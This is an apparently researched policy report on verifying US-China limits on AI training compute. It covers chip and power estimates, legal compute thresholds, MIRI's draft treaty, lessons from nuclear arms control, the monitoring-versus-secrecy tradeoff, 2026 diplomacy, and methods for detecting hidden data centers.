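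Inspectors inside the factories could get a much more accurate count than this by recording serial numbers. They would need to, because a one percent error in a stock of 15 million chips is 150,000 chips, enough for the largest publicly known training run.

Records from ASML and TSMC would also contain little information about chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. That ratio should fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. An agreement between the United States and China would also need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, which will matter more the longer the two governments wait.

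### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

A limit on training compute gives a verifier something to look for only if breaking it takes a noticeable number of chips. At 40 percent of its top speed, as in the earlier example, an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so in that time it delivers

4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

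The largest publicly known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing that total by the FLOP one H100 would contribute to a run gives about 145,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 145 megawatts at 1 kilowatt per chip.

The table does the same for smaller runs. Its last column shows how long each run would take at the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

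| Training run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Power at 1 kW each | Time using all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 35 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 2.4 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 145 MW | 12 days |

The power figure is the roughest of the assumptions. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 per chip, before cooling and networking. Newer chips do more work per watt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed for the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at a little over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. Huawei's chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power draw of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A run the size of Grok 4's might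 therefore need 100 to 300 megawatts, depending on whose chips the developer used.

A state that wanted to avoid attention could also train more slowly. Over a full year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 8,000 H100 chips. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers could halve that number, because the H100's rated speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

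A site at the top of the table would be hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world were above 100 megawatts in 2023. There are more now, but a secret 145-megawatt site would still require a major construction project and a matching power supply. A site at the bottom of the table would have almost no distinctive physical signs, since 290 chips fit into 37 servers and draw about as much electricity as a few hundred American homes.

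The last column shows a different difficulty, which is that a forbidden run at a very large declared site might take only a few days. The building would look the same throughout. Sites are also still growing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. (GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.) A site's size can therefore reveal it if it is undeclared, but at a declared site inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing.

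### Compute thresholds in law

Governments already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The largest known training run used 50 times the threshold amount of compute. The Act allows changes to the threshold but has no formula for raising it automatically.

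California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold to require developers to report to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

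Regulators are worried about capabilities, but Belfield explains that they chose compute because a developer has to plan it before training. A compute threshold can therefore apply before the model exists, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

But these laws rely on developers to report their own figures. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check them. Outsiders also cannot determine training compute by examining a finished model. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. That is reasonable for a database, but it would be circular for a regulator, who is supposed to use compute to predict capability.

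Biden's order came closest to a rule that an inspector could check, because it also required owners to report any cluster in a single data center that had fast enough internal connections and could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, which an inspector could count.

### The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

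The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that AI far more intelligent than people, built under present conditions, would most likely kill everyone. In November 2025, four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with commentary on each article. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet. The draft shows what an agreement that relied mainly on compute would look like.

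It divides training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, present at the site, must both agree in writing before the run starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medical technology. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10²³ FLOP.

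The ban would cover models that are already common, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will let developers train more capable models with the same compute. The second reason is also why the draft restricts research into such algorithms.

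Outsiders could not realistically police a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since breaking it takes only 290 chips running for 100 days. The draft therefore also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. To stop owners from splitting a cluster up on paper, the rule covers chips in different places if they work together or have fast connections. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

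The hardware rule helps enforce the main training rule. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years at the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume. An owner who kept to the hardware rule could hardly break the main training rule by accident, and doing so on purpose would take years. The hardware rule gives much less protection to the lower limit on further training of existing models, because the same 16 chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in six months, or ten weeks at the faster speed, without being inspected.

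Under the treaty, inspectors would monitor the production of memory and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly, and follow each new chip until its owner installed it in a declared facility. Production would stop wherever they could not do this. TSMC's location complicates inspections, because China does not accept Taiwan as a state that could sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections of its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

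The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. A technical body under the Council would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Both governments would also keep monitoring each other through their own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the technical body completely. The Council would decide by consensus, as the UN talks on autonomous weapons do, but at first only two governments would have to agree.

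### What a limit on compute does not cover

MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

The size of a training run also doesn't determine how people will use the model. A company could train a model legally, with inspectors watching, and an intelligence agency could then use it to plan cyberattacks. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of even a very large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Anyone who steals the model file can run it elsewhere. A treaty that covered use would have to monitor inference, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

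A compute limit would do almost nothing about autonomous weapons. A small object-recognition program uses about 10¹⁰ operations to process an image and about three times as many to train on one. Training it on a million images, a hundred times each, would take around 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. A single H100 could do it in about two hours. Compute may make frontier training easier to verify than autonomy, but it doesn't give the negotiators on autonomous weapons the marker they lacked.

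### How far the comparison with uranium holds

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to produce, and the quantity used affects how powerful the resulting AI system or weapon is. Belfield adds that the chip industry is more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Belfield also says that a 960-megawatt Amazon data center campus and the nuclear power plant beside it can both be detected and monitored.

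The comparison with nuclear material is weaker here because chips give an inspector less to measure. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, so a detector can sometimes find them inside a closed container, as American inspectors did with Soviet warheads. A chip in a box gives off nothing, and a chip in use gives off heat like any other electronics. An inspector can also test a sample of uranium to see how enriched it is. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. No test on a chip will show whether its owner is going to use it to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

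In that respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. Centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, so the IAEA keeps checking enrichment plants after it has counted the machines. The IAEA can also weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out, but a training run produces a file, which can be copied without removing the original.

Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which a state could make one. Advances in engineering don't change that figure, but the FLOP needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve.

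Critics of the nuclear comparison most often point to AI's civilian uses. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, and reports the common complaint that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest presumably had nothing to do with frontier training. Inspectors of enrichment plants deal with a small industry, but inspectors of AI chips would be in buildings full of other companies' data. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to resist access most in that situation.

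Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful despite such differences, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. One lesson is about who controls the supply. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose account Hatz summarizes, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. The concentration of the chip industry in the United States and friendly countries makes chips easier to count, but it also gives China a reason to see a limit on chips the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

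## The case that a visible signal is not enough

A state can refuse to let inspectors into its data centers even if they could tell whether it was complying. Coe and Vaynman, who described the transparency-security tradeoff, consider such refusals the main reason rivals seldom limit their arms. If they are right, better ways to count chips will not be enough to produce an agreement.

### Why arms control is rare

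Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the world spent about 2.2 percent of its economic output on armed forces in 2016, and that two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money by cutting their forces in step. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so the question is why states won't allow this.

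They answer it with a model of bargaining between a state that might arm and a state that monitors it. In a simplified notation, the first state can be trusted to keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the state would gain from having the new weapons instead of being caught, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war. The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, because the weapons appear (λ) or because the monitors detect an unfinished effort (τ). A greater temptation requires a larger τ, which sets a minimum level of monitoring.

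There is also a maximum level of monitoring, because inspectors learn about more than compliance. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge, through an attack or a military build-up, than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring suits both sides. The model therefore predicts that states will agree without inspections if spies and satellites are good enough, will accept inspections if these reveal little besides compliance, and otherwise will not agree.

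Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. The powers failed to limit air forces. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit, and Britain did not want inspectors. The Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and British ministers thought France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

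Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the agency that protected him. The United States was trying to bring about Saddam's overthrow at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

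During the Cold War, talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. In the early INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Both sides later accepted the narrower inspections in the treaty.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The transparency-security tradeoff was therefore present in some very large arms races, but the figure doesn't measure how much spending the tradeoff caused, because nobody can say how many agreements the rivals would have reached without it.

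### How three problems could feed one another

Daley takes this tradeoff as the first of three warnings for AI. The second is that better analysis makes the same data more revealing. A satellite or sensor may spare a state from hosting inspectors, but AI systems could combine the readings with job advertisements, publications and shipping records to work out things the state never meant to disclose. A state also has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data with the analytical tools available in ten years. The third is that science alone cannot determine how much verification is adequate, and politicians have to decide how much doubt they can accept.

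Daley's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears espionage shares less data, which leaves the verifier less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the verifier's country point to the uncertainty and demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage. An improvement in monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

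History only partly supports that conclusion. Better satellites made SALT I possible, and Coe and Vaynman list advances in sensing among the factors that should make arms control easier. The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. A state can collect satellite images without the other side's consent, so better analysis of them reduces the need for inspections. Operating logs are available only if their owner agrees to share them, and better analysis gives the owner more reason to refuse. For AI, this suggests that technical progress will help agreements that a state can check from outside more than agreements that depend on records from inside a data center.

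### Three inspections or seven

Daley's main historical example is the test-ban dispute of 1963. Neither the Soviet offer of three inspections a year nor the American demand for seven was based on seismological calculations. Even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many were necessary, according to the State Department's official record of the period, *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

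The gap between the American and Soviet positions shrank from 17 inspections to four as seismology improved, but the governments did not close it. In August 1960 the Americans suggested 20 inspections and the Soviets countered with three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The American demand later fell to ten and then seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* observed in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made even seven look unnecessary, although the US government still maintained that underground explosions below five kilotons could be concealed.

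The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a nuclear test ban in the summer of 1963 after dropping underground tests from the proposal. They then no longer needed inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and finished negotiating in 12 days. Negotiators on AI could similarly limit only what satellites can see, such as the number of very large data centers. But that would let countries continue training models inside the permitted data centers, just as the test ban let the two countries continue testing underground.

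Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain the politics behind such numbers. One argument over the test ban concerned cavity decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on the geology, whether a state could build such a cavity unnoticed, and what other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and said any remaining possibility of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters emphasised how difficult decoupling would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

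A compute threshold would invite the same argument. If a government said it could reliably find a secret site large enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a critic could reply that the government ought to be able to find one a tenth that size. Engineers could estimate the chance of detecting each site, but they could not determine what chance a legislature should accept.

Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics is a less important cause than this account suggests. In their view, hawks are hard to satisfy only because the inspections that would satisfy them reveal too much. Yet their own INF case seems to support Gallagher as well. Soviet leaders stopped opposing inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. That was a political judgment about the tradeoff, and different leaders might not have made it. Vaynman has since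 given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that follows a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### What monitoring would reveal in a shared data center

Suppose that one hall of a data center serves commercial customers, another is used to train an AI company's next model, and a third is used for intelligence analysis. To check whether anyone there has broken a compute threshold, an inspector might ask for three kinds of record. Daley describes in general terms what a rival could learn from them, and the risks for this data center might be as follows.

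| Record | What it would help to check | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Whether the site is large enough for a forbidden run | How much compute the state could switch to military work in a crisis |
| Power records | When the chips were busy, and for how long | The company's development schedule, equipment failures, sudden surges in intelligence work |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips were working on one training run | How the company organises its training, and which halls work for the government |

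The chip count is probably the least sensitive. Epoch AI already publishes estimates for the largest American and Chinese sites, so an official count would mostly confirm what a rival government knows. It could still be embarrassing, as British stocks were in the 1930s, if it showed that many of the chips were broken or idle.

Power records reveal more because they show changes over time. The load from customers usually rises and falls with the time of day, while a large training run draws a lot of power for weeks. Anyone with the hourly figures could estimate when the company will finish its next model. If the load in the intelligence hall doubled on the night of a military crisis, the rival would learn that too. Network traffic might be even more sensitive, even if inspectors saw only its volume and timing, because the pattern of exchanges between chips depends on how engineers divided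 the model.

Some of this information may matter less than its owners think. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, argues that most frontier AI companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. That is plausible for industry-wide figures on training compute, but it doesn't apply to an intelligence agency's hourly power use.

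Negotiators could exempt the intelligence hall. Coe and Vaynman point out that the nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. That exemption was tolerable because a bomb also needs fissile material, which Iran would have had to make in the kind of plant inspectors were watching. A hall full of AI chips needs nothing comparable from the rest of the site, so if it was large enough, its owner could do the whole forbidden run there. An exemption would be safe only for halls too small to matter, and inspectors would have to confirm their size.

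### Whether a leading state would agree

The agreement in Daley's test case is meant only to spare each side a surprise, so it does not require anyone to stop training. Daley thinks it could appeal to both governments as long as neither expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. A leading state that did expect this would have no reason to join, since the notice would help its rival respond in time, though the state that was behind might welcome the agreement.

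In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always make a deal, however decisive the weapon, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance. The state that might build the weapon would accept concessions in return for not building it, and both would save the cost of the race. But Coe and Vaynman treat arming purely as an expense, while developers of frontier AI also earn income by selling their models. The concessions would have to cover that lost income as well as the lost military advantage. The leader would also need to believe that it could regain its lead if the concessions stopped, which is doubtful if the rival has used the time to catch up.

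A country that is ahead may also use arms control to keep its lead. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as the three purposes for which states negotiate, and argues that the Nixon administration combined several of them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States might accept a limit that preserved its lead in chips, but China would have good reason to refuse it.

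The public positions of the two governments in 2026 roughly fit Daley's expectation. In September, President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But calling for coordination commits a government to far less than offering to open its data centers to inspection, and China does not appear to have made such an offer publicly.

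A country that leads in AI might still want a limit if it feared its own technology. ThePrint reported in September 2026 that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other top American laboratories had called for "pacing the frontier" to manage the global risks of advanced AI. A government that shared their concern would have a reason to slow down while ahead, provided its rival did the same. It would then have a greater need for verification, because it would have more to lose if the rival cheated.

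### Making monitoring acceptable

To slow the cycle, Daley proposes a design requirement called filterability. Monitoring should reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before governments relied on such a system, experts would test how much it leaked when someone queried it repeatedly or combined its answers with other data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but concedes that nobody has shown that a whole monitoring regime could withstand a hostile state. Filterability also cannot limit what intelligence services infer from their own sources.

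Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about secrecy. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker concludes that secrecy problems with AI chips would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control, if engineers first develop secure inspection methods that protect private data. However, Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear treaty overcame it, which leaves out the cases Coe and Vaynman emphasise, where the same difficulty prevented a treaty.

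Baker also finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where more was at stake. International inspectors got much stronger powers after Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. By this reasoning, a system that gave only limited assurance about compute would be worth having, because governments could expand it quickly after a crisis.

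Daley also wants experts from both countries to test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing, and spent two decades developing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for such a long process, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The experts would agree in advance on which forms of cheating to try, repeat one another's experiments, and publish how uncertain the results were. Critics who claimed that some trick would defeat the system would then have to address the test results. This might shorten the argument but not end it, since the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty despite those two decades of work.

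### Who would do the inspecting

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect a site and report only whether the state was complying. In the Uppsala University dataset that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, third-party inspection is more common in multilateral treaties. These use inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for bilateral treaties, in which the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. International institutions rely on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that work continuously, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

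An agreement between the United States and China alone would normally mean American inspectors in Chinese data centers and Chinese inspectors in American ones, which is the worst arrangement for protecting secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate. The inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection. The trigger would be automatic because states have been unwilling to demand a formal challenge inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally.

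Such an inspectorate would have trouble hiring. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An international body also has to convince each side that the other hasn't infiltrated it, which they might doubt given Iraq's experience with the CIA.

The dataset covers only treaties that states concluded, so it can suggest how to organise inspections but not whether rivals will agree to them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines a larger set of 128 treaties from the same university. Nearly 40 percent of them have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February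 2026 without a successor.

### Where governments stand

No publicly known agreement in force between states has a clause on verifying compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has many, but no government has adopted it. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents, and to keep humans in control of certain military decisions.

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from July 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue at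 their Beijing summit in May 2026, though at first only China announced it as an official result.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments formally set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover testing models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had still not said publicly what counted as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

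The two leaders agreed at their summit on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reported that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

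The two governments have twice made statements about human control, which inspectors could hardly verify, but none about limiting compute, which would be easier to verify. A statement of principle commits a government to little and requires no inspections. Verifiability evidently does not determine which subjects rivals agree on first, though it may matter more once they try to turn a principle into a binding limit.

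Neither government is well prepared to negotiate such a limit. Asia Society's analysis found that in both countries the officials who know how to evaluate frontier models are mostly not the ones with authority. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop them from releasing a model. China has no body with a clear mandate to assess the risks of frontier models.

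Some of the pressure for verification comes from the AI industry. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing the development of AI by automated systems. This is a much smaller request than a treaty. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools and so has an interest in the outcome, says they might prove, for example, that certain chips are only running models and not training them, or that a company is training a model with the code and data it had agreed to use.

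Researchers from China and the West have begun to work on the question together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. They examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary ways of checking them, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They also want research on verification that both countries can trust. They do not propose a finished scheme, and say that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

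## Whether hidden chips and data centers can be found

Inspectors who have counted every chip a government has declared still don't know whether it has others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international agreements on AI. It found that the proposals included many ways to monitor known chips but gave less attention to hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centers that a state has not declared and the verifier does not know of.

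Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any stock of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under the agreement's control. They divide this into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding chips that already existed when the agreement began. For each task they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute at which a measure stops working. If satellites could find every secret site with 10,000 chips but none with 1,000, the breaking point would lie between those two numbers.

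Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as the compute threshold falls, because a smaller site leaves less evidence. A lower threshold also makes declared chips more expensive to monitor, but inspectors watch each chip anyway, and they can have a facility's power cut if they can't tell what it is doing. New chips come from so few factories that governments could, in the worst case, halt production. A secret chip factory might become feasible if the threshold fell far enough, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

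They largely assume that the other two tasks are achievable, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. But their argument about hidden chips doesn't depend on those assumptions. If governments track all new chips, the verifier has to search for hidden ones only once, at the start.

### What a data center looks like from outside

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: this cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In the United States, owners of diesel generators also normally need an air-quality permit, which records the number of generators and the power of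 each.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller. The last column of the table adds the largest training run each site could complete in a year, running at 40 percent of top speed as in the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
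| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The largest of these sites needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a building that small would look odd. The cooling for a site with only 1,000 H100-equivalents would not look unusual.

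The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings as data centers from satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate relies on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit could also be higher in some cases. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. It expects that design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in the same space.

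Electricity records can reveal a data center in an ordinary-looking building. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's load is high and fairly flat. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines that average 75 megawatts each. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could conceivably visit all the data centers above 10 megawatts, but a load of 0.1 megawatts is typical of millions of American businesses. Utilities would also have to hand over their records, so this method depends on cooperation much more than satellites do.

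Intercepting communications is less promising, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so a verifier couldn't use them to search a whole country, but they could help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site.

Whether these methods are good enough depends on the training limit a treaty sets. Four of the eight proposals set a limit above which training would be illegal, and two of those set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. A secret site would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents and 80 megawatts to reach that in a year, and satellites would have a good chance of finding it if nobody had disguised it. Another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, which a site could reach in a year with about 800 H100-equivalents, too few for the site to stand out from ordinary buildings. The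 Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it has to rely on registered chips instead.

### More compute from the same power

Satellite images help analysts estimate how much heat a site can remove, and so how much power it can use. They don't show how much computing the site gets from that power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in the same database, covers a Google data center in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts, or about 4.5 times the compute with 1.7 times the power.

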